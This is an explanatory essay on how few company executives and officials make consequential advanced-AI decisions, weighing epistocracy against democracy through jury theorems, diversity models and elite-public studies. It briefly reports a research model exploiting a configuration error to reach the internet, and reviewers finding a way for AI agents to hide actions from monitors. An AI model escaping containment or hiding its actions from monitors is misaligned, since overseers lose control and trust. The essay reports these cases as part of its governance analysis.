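# Concentration of consequential AI decisions in a few company and state leaders

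## Who makes the decisions about advanced AI, and why that is disputed

Decisions are concentrated when a few people make choices that affect very many, and hardly anyone else can block or reverse them. In advanced artificial intelligence (AI), those people are the leaders of a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, and a small circle of government officials. Companies that train the most capable general AI models are called frontier developers. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Google, Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI.

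Developers first train an AI model by using thousands of chips to adjust its internal numbers over weeks or months until it performs well. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Large training runs are so expensive that someone senior has to approve them, and someone must then decide who may use the model and for what.

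Critics argue that leaving these decisions to so few people endangers everyone. Others reply that small, well-informed groups judge such matters better than the public does. Historical cases and experiments can test much of this disagreement, but not the part about who has the right to decide, regardless of how well the decisions turn out.

### The decisions, and who could stop them

Companies take five of the decisions at stake and governments take three.

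- Starting a training run. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while staff tried smaller ones, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company's leaders choose when such a run begins. Their board could overrule them, but no federal agency has to give permission.
- Using a model inside the company. Anthropic hands a growing share of its own AI development to Claude, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Executives decide how far this goes, their board could stop them, and outsiders learn of it mostly from what the company publishes.
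- Releasing a model. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic kept a model named Mythos Preview off general release while using it to find more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities, as HotHardware described in *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. The company decides this too, though courts and consumer agencies have some power over a product once it is on sale.
- Setting a model's values. Anthropic writes a document that it calls Claude's constitution. With a nonprofit partner it once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the text, but the newsletter Obsolete points out that the company was free to ignore their answers.
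- Pausing. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It restarted on 1 October and told the public on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI chose both dates.
- Buying AI for the state. The US Department of Defense has a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, as The Decoder noted in *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Anthropic refused to allow its models in autonomous weapons, and in 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to a news account headed *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Courts can review such an order and Congress controls the budget.
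- Controlling exports. The US Commerce Department licenses sales of advanced AI chips abroad, and so decides which Nvidia chips Chinese buyers may have. Congress could rewrite the rules.
- Keeping secrets. Claude runs on classified government networks through partners such as the data company Palantir, The Decoder reported. Officials decide what stays classified. Members of Congress with the right clearance can question them, while voters don't know what there is to question.

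The group of government officials who make these decisions is, if anything, getting smaller. On 4 October 2026 President Donald Trump assigned a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. It is led by four officials and headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ETV Bharat reported in *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) that the four report to Trump and his chief of staff, and that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, continues to advise the president on AI. The announcement followed a voluntary safety accord between the White House and six technology companies and did not state any oversight powers for the new group, as El Cronista observed in *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

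### The argument against concentration

In outline the critics' argument runs like this:

1. The choices affect everyone, and some of their effects may be irreversible.
2. Few people make them.
3. Rivalry shortens deliberation.
4. Checks are weak, a check being a person or body outside the deciding group with the power to delay, change or stop a decision.
5. So errors and self-interest go uncorrected, and people who had no part in the decision bear the cost.

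Someone who regards AI as an ordinary product will reject the premise that decisions about it are unusually consequential, but people inside the companies readily accept it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making models pursue the goals their makers intend), wrote in 2026 that AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance above 10% within a decade. The remark comes from a hostile source, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The Institute campaigns against the race to build advanced AI, and it quoted Hubinger to show that Anthropic understands the risk it is running.

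*Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a reason to expect even fewer people to make these decisions in future. Large projects have always needed many workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Leaders must convince those people that the plan is at least tolerable. The workers' ability to refuse is an informal check on leaders, and replacing them with AI systems would remove it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a similar worry that drone armies might leave too few "fingers on the button". These are forecasts, and 80,000 Hours itself lists forces that work against concentration, such as strong commercial competition, or a speed-up in AI research that doesn't last and lets those who are behind catch up.

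The premise about rivalry rests on race pressure, the incentive to move faster or take more risk because a rival may get there first. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," a remark that Financial Express repeated in *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Anthropic's leaders argue that a company that slows down alone only changes who is in front. Race pressure did not stop OpenAI from pausing twice in 2026, for two weeks and 11 days, and Help Net Security reported that the tighter security rules caused the company significant costs and delays. Both pauses came after something had already gone wrong, so they are evidence that leaders can resist the pressure briefly, just after a scare.

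OpenAI has promised to slow or stop its own work "whenever we find that proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk", but OpenAI itself decides whether the risk is unacceptable. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the company's internal systems in 2026. They found flaws, including a way for AI agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times reported on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed, that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Their work was a useful independent review, meaning one by people who did not make the judgment under review and do not gain from its result, but such a review acts as a check only if the reviewers can also delay the company's work.

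The conclusion also depends on the people in charge making errors worth correcting. Anthropic has supplied some evidence that its own management does. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), when the company amended the prospectus for its stock-market listing in November 2026, it told investors that it had failed to notice large accelerations in its own research until after they had happened, and that this could happen again. It added that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatic AI-driven progress. 凤凰网 mentions sceptics who see such passages as advertising. That may be true of the claim about imminent progress, but it is less likely to be true of an admission that management missed something important in its own laboratory.

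Self-interest is harder to judge. Anthropic's leaders have an obvious reason to press on, since a stock market listing could value the company at about $1.5 trillion. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accuses them of warning the public about self-improving AI while selling it to investors as a "competitive advantage". But a co-founder of xAI, a direct competitor, signed the Institute's statement, so the signatories' motives deserve scrutiny too.

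### What executives say about their own power

Amodei has been more open about this than most. In February 2026 he told the podcast host Nikhil Kamath that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable with the amount of concentration of power" in the industry. He said it had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that there was a certain randomness in who ended up leading the companies, as the journalist Angelo reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (2026). If chance picked the leaders, their position is not evidence that they have unusually good judgment.

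In November, Amodei went further in a long post, which NDTV Profit printed in *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He was responding to an Axios report of a view, supposedly common inside Anthropic, that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. Advocates of autocracy, he wrote, have claimed since antiquity that it decides better and faster than democracy. He doubted that, but said that even if it were true, no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He thought the same reasoning rules out government by AI, and he called for legitimate democratic processes. On narrower matters, such as how much work to automate, he thought no single decision-maker does or should decide everything, since society, governments, companies and consumers each settle some of them.

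Sam Altman of OpenAI also said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future", and Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected any handover of society to AI. These statements are about keeping humans in charge, but they leave open which humans. Having seven founders direct every AI system would satisfy them as well as having parliaments do it.

The newsletter Obsolete challenged Amodei on this, arguing that a real democratic process would start with whether to build the technology at all, and that nobody voted on that. It also saw a conflict in his timeline. When CBS asked whether he would give the technology up to the government, Amodei said he favoured some form of joint oversight by several democratic governments and called it "the work of years", but he has also written that very powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If both are right, the decisions will be made before the democratic oversight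 is in place. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the literary scholar O'Sullivan disputes the premise that the technology is coming whatever anyone does. He argues that people who accept this premise stop asking whether to build such systems, and so concede that "a small group of technologists should determine our future", in a passage that Slashdot quoted in *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*.

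### The reply: small groups decide better

OpenAI's monitoring software inspects the model's internal activity at every step. When it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An electorate could not do this job, because most people lack the training to read the evidence and the time to acquire it. The company also could not safely show them the evidence, because a public description of an unrepaired flaw would show attackers how to exploit it.

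Defenders of small groups say that much of AI policy resembles that alarm. Legislatures take years to pass a bill, while AI models change within months. Amodei gave this as his reason for not yet letting representative governments help write Claude's constitution, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "the legislative process is so slow". In October 1962, President Kennedy and a small circle of advisers resolved the Cuban missile crisis in 13 days, mostly in secret, and it is hard to imagine a public debate doing better. Democracies have also chosen to leave some questions to specialists. Committees of economists set interest rates and scientific panels advise on new medicines, because legislators learned that they did these things badly. Clayton has pointed to financial regulators, who developed their risk models with the banks, as a pattern for AI.

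Two further points make the reply stronger than people usually acknowledge. If careful people give up control, less careful ones may take it. Voters also do not reliably choose caution. Americans elected a president who has ruled out federal AI regulation, while some of the executives critics want to restrain have been asking for it.

Political theorists call the full version of this view epistocracy, rule in which political power depends on knowledge or competence. Anthropic's prospectus contains a limited corporate version, the claim that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The opposing view, epistemic democracy, holds that democratic procedures are justified partly because they tend to reach good decisions. Both sides can draw support from jury theorems, mathematical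 results on when a majority decides better than a single good judge.

The reply conflates separate issues. The 30 minutes apply to one alarm, but the rule that sets them applied to every later alarm, and whoever wrote it could have shown it to outsiders before adopting it. Similarly, a fire crew decides what to do at a burning house, but the town council decides how many engines to buy. The comparison with expert committees is also incomplete. Members of a medicines panel normally may not own shares in the company whose drug they are reviewing, and they work under a law passed by elected legislators. Those precedents support decisions by experts, but they give much less support to decisions by executives who are both experts and owners.

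### Is control really so concentrated?

The dispute may rest on a false premise, because it is possible that nobody controls AI. Several frontier developers compete with one another, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are said to trail the best closed models by only a few months. Courts, investors and legislatures also constrain the companies. On this view, claims that control is concentrated describe a dozen famous people rather than the industry.

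Competition limits what any one company can charge or keep to itself, but it does not let one company stop another's training run, and it can make dangerous experiments more likely. Suppose five developers each consider the same hazardous run, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If the developers make the same mistakes because they rely on the same information or assumptions, the chance falls back towards 10%, but then the rivals provide no independent check on one another's judgment. Amodei says that the companies' products do not differ materially in how they approach automation.

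Open-weight models spread the use of AI widely, which is a real answer to worries about monopoly but a weaker one to worries about accidents. Whoever trains the most capable model encounters its dangers first, and an open-weight model released months later does not help if the damage is irreversible. A few people also decide whether to publish the weights, and they cannot recall the copies afterward. The lag between the leading model and open-weight models might grow. 80,000 Hours describes how the first developer to automate AI research could increase its lead over the others.

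Investors have less control than the objection assumes, at least at Anthropic. A company of seven co-founders holds a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO*. Four of the seven can direct that vote, according to Protos's *Anthropic IPO Live*. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, meant to have five trustees with no financial stake, elects and removes most of the board. The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, though a board it chose presumably could. Anthropic has also used an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, on the committee that nominates directors, as KSL reported in *Who controls powerful AI?*.

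There is a decent argument for this design. Investors might well punish a company for delaying a profitable model, and the structure lets the founders and trustees put safety first. But it does not spread the decision, because it replaces the judgment of many shareholders, whose main interest is money, with that of about a dozen people with a mission.

Courts usually act only after the harm is done. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the subject at its annual meetings. Legal liability can therefore hurt even a very large company, and the prospect of it surely makes some executives more careful. Clayton relies on this when he says that existing product-liability and consumer-protection laws can deal with harms from AI, as Asianet Newsable reported in *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI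 Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But compensation only works if there are survivors to receive it, and a secret or purely internal use of a model may never come before a court.

Legislatures have the strongest check because they can make a company's promises legally binding. By the autumn of 2026, Congress had not used this power on training runs. The government's most severe intervention against a frontier developer came from a single official, Hegseth.

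The objection is therefore partly right, because a few people do not control markets or the everyday use of AI. However, they mostly control decisions to train AI systems, deploy them internally, or resume after an accident, and the critics' argument depends on those decisions.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Separating factual questions from value questions makes much of the dispute over expertise easier to work through. Factual questions are about what will happen, such as how likely an accident is. Value questions are about what is acceptable, such as what chance of disaster someone may impose on others. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% answers a factual question, whether or not it is correct. Whether a company may go on working when the risk is 10%, 1% or one in a million is a value question. Two engineers who agree on every number can still disagree about what risk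 is acceptable, and knowing how to train a model gives neither of them special authority on that question.

The case for epistocracy is strongest on factual questions, though even there expert judgment can be unreliable. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could perform all human tasks by 2047. When asked in the same survey about automating all human occupations, which is nearly the same question, they put the 50% point at 2116, 69 years later. Such experts are still worth consulting, but a government would be unwise to treat their forecasts as measurements.

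A single sentence can also raise both kinds of question. OpenAI's promise to stop at an "unacceptable" risk requires someone to estimate the risk and decide what is unacceptable, and the promise leaves both to OpenAI. Even a technical-looking rule can contain a value judgment. Under the 30-minute rule, the teams pause the work unless they can show that the alarm is false. The opposite rule, to continue unless they can show that the alarm is real, would use the same facts and software. Choosing between them means deciding how many needless interruptions to accept to avoid missing one breakout.

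### What to ask of each case

Small groups have often made decisions for everyone, as did the wartime physicists who calculated whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Kennedy's advisers on Cuba, and the managers who launched the space shuttle Challenger. Both sides of the dispute cite the cases that suit them, so it helps to ask the same questions about each one.

- Was the question factual, a value question, or a mixture? A group that got its physics right has not thereby shown that it was entitled to take the risk.
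- How much time was there? The defence from urgency covers a decision that had to fall within days. It does not cover one that merely felt urgent.
- Who reviewed the judgment independently? Colleagues who share the group's assumptions may only repeat its errors.
- Could dissent stop the decision, or only go on record?
- What was secret, and from whom? Keeping a weapon design from an enemy is different from keeping a risk estimate from the people exposed to it.
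- How far was the outcome luck?

The last of these is the easiest to neglect, because a good outcome makes the people who reached it look wise. If one method of making decisions leads to disaster once in ten tries and another does so once in a hundred, a single good outcome has a probability of 0.90 under the first and 0.99 under the second. Seeing that outcome should therefore shift the odds toward the safer method by a factor of only 1.1.

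## When a few informed judges do better than many, and when they do not

A single good outcome reveals little about the method behind it, so theorists have tried to calculate in advance which groups are likely to be right. The French mathematician and philosopher Marquis de Condorcet published the oldest such calculation, the jury theorem, in 1785. People usually cite it to support large electorates, but with slightly different numbers it supports a small panel of experts.

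### The jury theorem

Condorcet imagined a group choosing by majority vote between two options, only one of which is correct. He assumed that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent, so learning that one voter was wrong gives no reason to suspect another. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the probability of a correct majority approaches 100% as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to tosses of a coin slightly biased toward the truth, where a few tosses may mislead but thousands will almost always show the bias.

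Suppose that three experts are each right 80% of the time, so that p = 0.8. Their majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has the probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

The panel is right in 89.6% of cases, nearly ten percentage points more often than any one member. Suppose instead that 1,001 ordinary voters are each right 52% of the time. On average, about 521 of them choose correctly, and a majority requires 501. Chance typically shifts the number of correct votes by about 16 either way, so the majority is right in about 89.7% of cases, roughly as often as the panel of three experts.

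If the same voters are each right only 48% of the time, their majority is right in about 10% of cases, and adding more voters lowers that figure. A difference of four percentage points in individual accuracy therefore determines whether the crowd matches the experts or does far worse than a coin toss. Nobody has measured whether members of the public are right more or less than half the time when judging whether a given AI system is dangerous.

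The theorem's advantage for larger groups can also disappear when the new members are less able than the old ones. A judge who is right 80% of the time gains from adding two colleagues only if each is right more than two-thirds of the time. With two colleagues at 70%, the majority is right in about 83% of cases. With two at 60%, it is right in about 74%, which is worse than the judge would do alone.

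A reviewer can also have a good average and still miss the cases that matter most. If 5 of every 100 AI systems would cause a disaster, a reviewer who approves all of them is right 95% of the time but misses every dangerous one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a person's general competence from their competence on particular kinds of case, and people who are usually right may be usually wrong when the evidence is misleading. An expert panel with an excellent record on ordinary systems has not shown that it can recognise the rare dangerous one.

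### When everyone makes the same mistake

Voters who have never met and who cast secret ballots can still make the same mistakes, for example because they read the same report, learned the same methods or worked in the same noisy room. Condorcet's assumption of independence rules out these correlated errors.

In a simple model, everyone follows one shared source in half of all cases, and that source is no more reliable than a single member of the group. In the other half, they judge independently, as before. The experts' majority is then right in about 85% of cases (0.5 × 89.6% + 0.5 × 80%), and the voters' majority in about 71% (0.5 × 89.7% + 0.5 × 52%).

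| Group | Each member is right | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, shared source in half of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 experts | 80% | 89.6% | 85% |
| 1,001 voters | 52% | 89.7% | 71% |
| 1,001 voters | 48% | 10% | 29% |
| Unlimited number of voters | 52% | almost 100% | 76% |

The 52% voters lose more than the experts because nearly all of their accuracy came from having many voters, and extra voters add nothing when everyone copies the same source. Even an unlimited number of them could not be right more than 76% of the time.

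The experts' apparent advantage here comes from a model with the same amount of copying in both groups. Three colleagues probably share more with one another than 1,001 strangers do. If the colleagues share everything, they are in effect one expert, and the panel is right 80% of the time regardless of its size.

Experts with the same training have the same blind spots, and those with the same employer also share internal data and deadlines. A financial stake is worse than either because it biases them all toward the answer that lets the product ship. Suppose that in half of all cases the stake leads all three experts to the same answer, and that this answer is right only 40% of the time. The panel is then right in about 65% of cases, which is worse than one disinterested expert working alone.

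Anthropic's seven co-founders all came from OpenAI, now work for the same company and own shares in it. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than agreement among seven people with separate backgrounds and nothing to gain. Even if each of them has good judgment, an outsider of slightly lower ability may add more to the decision than an eighth insider would. METR and Redwood Research, which examined OpenAI's systems in 2026, were outsiders in this sense, although people who work on AI safety tend to read the same papers whoever employs them.

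Discussion makes people's judgments more alike, but it also gives each person more information, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the gain in competence should usually outweigh the added similarity. Groups whose members know different things gain most because they have more to tell each other. But discussion is difficult in large groups, and members may make less effort because each feels less responsible. The experiment in *The more the merrier?* suggests that even when members work separately, large groups may be a poor choice for complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right. Judging whether an AI system is safe is often that kind of problem.

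### Diverse groups and groups of the best

Engineers usually work on a problem together, each improving on what the last one left, rather than voting on an answer as juries do. Lu Hong and Scott Page modelled this kind of work in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They arranged 2,000 values in a ring and set simple search programs to find the highest. Each program consisted of three different step sizes between 1 and 20, in a fixed order. A program with the steps 12, 4 and 13 checks the value 12 places ahead and moves there if it is higher. It then tries 4 places, then 13, then 12 again, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value. Of the 6,840 possible programs, ten picked at random did better as a team than the ten that performed best individually.

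They explained that the best programs resemble one another and so get stuck in the same places. They used "diversity" to mean different methods of attacking a problem, not necessarily differences of race, gender or age, as the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* made clear at the time.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem that seemed to generalise the result. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates the theorem with a small example. A problem has four possible solutions, a, b, c and d, from worst to best. The best solver can improve a to b and c to d, but can't improve b. A weaker solver can only improve b to c. Starting from a, the best solver gets stuck at b, and so would a hundred copies of it. If the two solvers take turns, they get from a to b to c to d.

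The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She showed that the theorem is false as printed, because Hong and Page left out the assumption that no two solutions are equally good. She thought the corrected version trivial, because its assumptions guarantee that any solver working alone sometimes fails and that all of them together always succeed. The theorem's best team consists of clones of the single best solver, which together achieve nothing that one copy could not. This comparison does not apply to hiring, because an employer cannot hire copies of the same applicant.

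Thompson objected that Hong and Page had credited diversity for results that came from randomness in their simulation. Computer scientists have known for decades that random choices can improve an algorithm. When Thompson built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, those teams did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that the result depends on how one measures diversity. Hong and Page compared programs position by position, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different although they contain the same steps. The two teams that Thompson printed from her own rerun support Singer, because her ten best programs use only 10 of the 20 possible step sizes, while the ten random programs use 19. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* describes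 the same mechanism, in which good search strategies tend to be alike, except on the most irregular problems, while a mixed team searches more widely and is less likely to get stuck all at once.

That defends the simulation better than the theorem. Romaniega notes that the published replies mostly address the simulation. He also built a version of the theorem without clones in which ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which reran Hong and Page's models, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models do not reliably show when.

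A second expert with the same blind spots as the first probably adds little. But the models do not support replacing experts with people picked at random, because every solver in the theorem leaves a solution as good as it was or better, whereas real people can talk a group out of a correct answer. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier research found that diversity matters more when people estimate a quantity, and ability matters more when they solve hard technical problems. Finding a security flaw in an AI system is a technical problem. Estimating the chance that some undiscovered flaw leads to a catastrophe is closer to estimating a quantity, but averaging many guesses only helps if they don't all err in the same direction.

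### Brennan's case for epistocracy

The best-known modern defence of epistocracy is *Against Democracy* (2016) by the philosopher Jason Brennan. He starts from a defendant's right to a jury that listens to the evidence. He argues that because governments also impose grave decisions on people by force, people have a similar right to competent decision-makers who act in good faith. Most voters know little about politics, and they have little reason to learn, since one vote almost never changes a result. Brennan concludes that if some form of epistocracy would govern better than democracy, we should prefer it.

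An article in the online magazine Erraticus (2019) describes several ways to give informed people more political power without letting experts rule alone. A state could require people to pass a test of political knowledge before voting, give extra votes to those who pass, or let a board of experts veto badly designed laws. It could also let everyone vote, record their knowledge and background, and estimate statistically what the same population would support if it were well informed.

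The jury theorem gives some support to extra votes for more competent voters. If we knew each voter's probability p of being right, and their errors were independent, the most accurate rule would weight each vote by log(p/(1 − p)). An expert who is right 80% of the time would then count for about 17 voters who are right 52% of the time. But a state would have to find out each person's p before it could use this formula.

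Brennan's case for relying on informed judges is strong when the question is how likely a given AI system is to cause a catastrophe, because most people can't interpret the evidence. It is harder to identify the people who can forecast one. A civics test would not find them, and no one has a record of correctly predicting AI catastrophes. AI researchers' forecasts are inconsistent, which is a reason to doubt their judgment too. Brennan's demand for good faith also counts against letting owners judge their own product, however competent they are. The veto he considers would let experts block decisions but not make them, which is the reverse of the present arrangement in frontier AI.

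The statistical version is the most interesting for deciding what likelihood of catastrophe is acceptable, because it keeps the public's values and is meant to correct only its ignorance. It resembles the political philosopher Thomas Christiano's proposal that citizens choose their society's aims and experts choose the means. A statistician would still have to separate the effect of knowledge from the effects of other traits that tend to accompany it. For example, if well-informed people tolerate more AI risk, that may be because they understand it or because more of them own technology shares.

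### Estlund's objection

The philosopher David Estlund accepts in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that some people judge political questions better than others, but he denies that this gives them any right to rule. He holds that political power is legitimate only if its justification is acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people will disagree about who the wise are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his position, nobody can establish others' superior competence beyond reasonable doubt, so those whom an epistocracy excludes could rightfully object to being ruled. Estlund adds that educated voters may share biases that nobody has yet noticed.

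Estlund's objection applies fully to deciding what likelihood of catastrophe is acceptable, but it gives no reason to ignore experts on how likely a catastrophe is, since asking an engineer for an estimate gives the engineer no power over anyone. A surgeon may know that an operation kills one patient in 100, but the patient decides whether to have it. An AI company that accepts a risk for the whole world both estimates the risk and decides for everyone else whether to take it.

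Brennan replies that reasonable people can also object to being ruled by the ignorant, so Estlund's standard would rule out democracy too. Estlund thinks democracy meets the standard because it does not ask anyone to accept that a particular group of fellow citizens is superior. They disagree about whether an equal vote is a fair starting point that needs no special defence, or one distribution of power among others, to be judged by its results. This question can be left open for AI executives, because they did not get their power by passing a test of competence.

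### Landemore's case for including everyone

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, defends democracy by the epistocrats' own standard, the quality of its decisions. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that inclusive groups that deliberate and then vote by majority are likely to make better decisions than small groups of able people. She reasons that nobody can know in advance which perspective the next political problem will require, so the safest course is to include as many as possible. Since millions of people cannot deliberate together, she proposes in *Open Democracy* (2020) to give real power to groups of citizens chosen by lot.

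She relies heavily on Hong and Page, so the problems with their theorem also affect her argument. Romaniega argues that politics does not meet the theorem's conditions and that the theorem, properly applied, would support a kind of epistocracy. But her conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the theorem. The philosopher of science Jeroen Van Bouwel reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how societies produce knowledge. He argues that excluding people who lack some body of knowledge deprives experts of information they need. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, applies the case for inclusion to AI, on the ground that the technology now affects healthcare, employment and justice.

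In estimating how likely a catastrophe is, Landemore's argument is strongest when the task is to find what specialists have overlooked. A nurse or a power-station operator may know how people use a system when they are tired or in a hurry. Citizens can also ask experts to justify what their whole profession assumes, as a citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did over genetic engineering in the 1970s. But thousands of people who have seen no evidence would mostly base their probability estimates on what they had all read in the news.

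The mathematics behind her argument is least useful for deciding what likelihood is acceptable. Jury theorems require a correct answer that exists independently of the vote, and it is controversial whether moral questions have one. Hong and Page's theorem also requires all the solvers to rank the possible outcomes in the same way, but people who disagree about how much danger to accept for a cure for cancer rank them differently.

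In *Epistocracy and Public Interests*, Malcolm gives a better reason for including everyone. Governments must consider the interests of everyone who can vote, or risk losing power. The argument requires only that voters can punish leaders who disregard them, not that voters are wise. It applies to decisions about acceptable risk, because leaders can easily leave out people who bear the risk but have no vote. Malcolm concedes that governments respond imperfectly to voters' interests. AI executives have even less reason to respond to those interests, because they face no election.

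### Philosophers on epistocracy and AI

*AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* considers rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any human or group of humans. It argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to such a system, but that epistocracy still fails because it would give a people too little opportunity to build its own record of moral achievement. On this view, democracy is valuable partly because a society works out its hard questions itself. This is a more developed form of Amodei's defence of self-determination, and it applies equally to rule by wise executives.

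For now the rulers are humans with wealth of their own. Calloni (2026), in *Democracy's Discontent*, coins the word "sophocracy" for a technology elite's combination of epistemic authority, economic power and political control, with the investor Peter Thiel as her main example. This combination is awkward for defenders of epistocracy, who justify power by knowledge, because here both the power and the reputation for knowledge may have come from wealth.

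### Do leaders reason differently?

All these arguments make assumptions about how much leaders differ from everyone else, and political scientists have tested some of those assumptions. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer collected 26 studies in which researchers ran the same experiment on ordinary people and on political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. Each experiment randomly varied something, such as the wording of a problem, and measured how much people's answers changed. Kertzer compared the effects of 162 such variations on the two groups. After correcting for the differences that chance would produce in so many comparisons, he found a significant difference between elites and the public in only 19, or about 12%.

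He also compared the foreign-policy opinions of 5,741 American leaders and 20,479 members of the public in surveys from 1975 to 2018. Their answers became much more alike once he adjusted for demographic differences such as education, with correlations between the two groups of 0.76 to 0.90, depending on the year. Much of the apparent gap thus seems to come from who becomes a leader, and much less of it from leaders thinking in a special way.

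The experimental half of this finding is less secure than it looks. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed that the result survives many changes of method. But when they dropped placebos and non-political questions and pooled similar tests, the share of significant differences rose to 23%. They also found that most of the experimental treatments had little effect on either group. Only 28 significantly affected the public, and 30 significantly affected elites. If a treatment affects neither group, the two will look the same whether or not they reason alike. Among the 28 treatments that affected the public, elites responded differently in 43%, and among the 30 that affected elites, the public responded differently in 63%. These percentages probably exaggerate the gap, since selecting cases where one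 group reacted strongly favours cases where the other reacted less.

This evidence does not support the idea that leaders are generally immune to the errors of ordinary people, though it does not establish that leaders and publics reason alike either. Experiments on framing or bias also do not test technical knowledge. An AI engineer may well read a security log better than the public would and still be just as easily swayed by how a question is framed.

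Leaders do not appear less self-serving than the public either. In five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, Bram found that all three groups were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. The experiments in *The expertise paradox* suggest that politicians who feel expert in a subject become more confident and may pay less attention to what voters want.

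Leaders who mean to respect the public's wishes can still get them wrong. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) found that foreign-policy elites misjudge public opinion, mostly because they stereotype the public and less because they assume it agrees with them. Company leaders may be better at this, but an executive who decides that the public would accept a certain risk of catastrophe could commission a survey to check.

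## The secret calculation of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, 1942 to 1946

In the summer of 1942, a few physicists in California had to judge whether an atomic bomb might start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Few people were better qualified to answer, and they got the answer right, but they worked in secret and almost nobody outside their project could check their work.

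### Who asked the question and who heard about it

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became director of the Los Alamos laboratory, had called a small meeting at Berkeley that July to find out whether an atomic bomb was feasible. Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski were among the theorists who came. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) recounts the tradition that they quickly decided it was feasible and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb would use the heat of that explosion to start fusion, in which light nuclei join and release still more energy.

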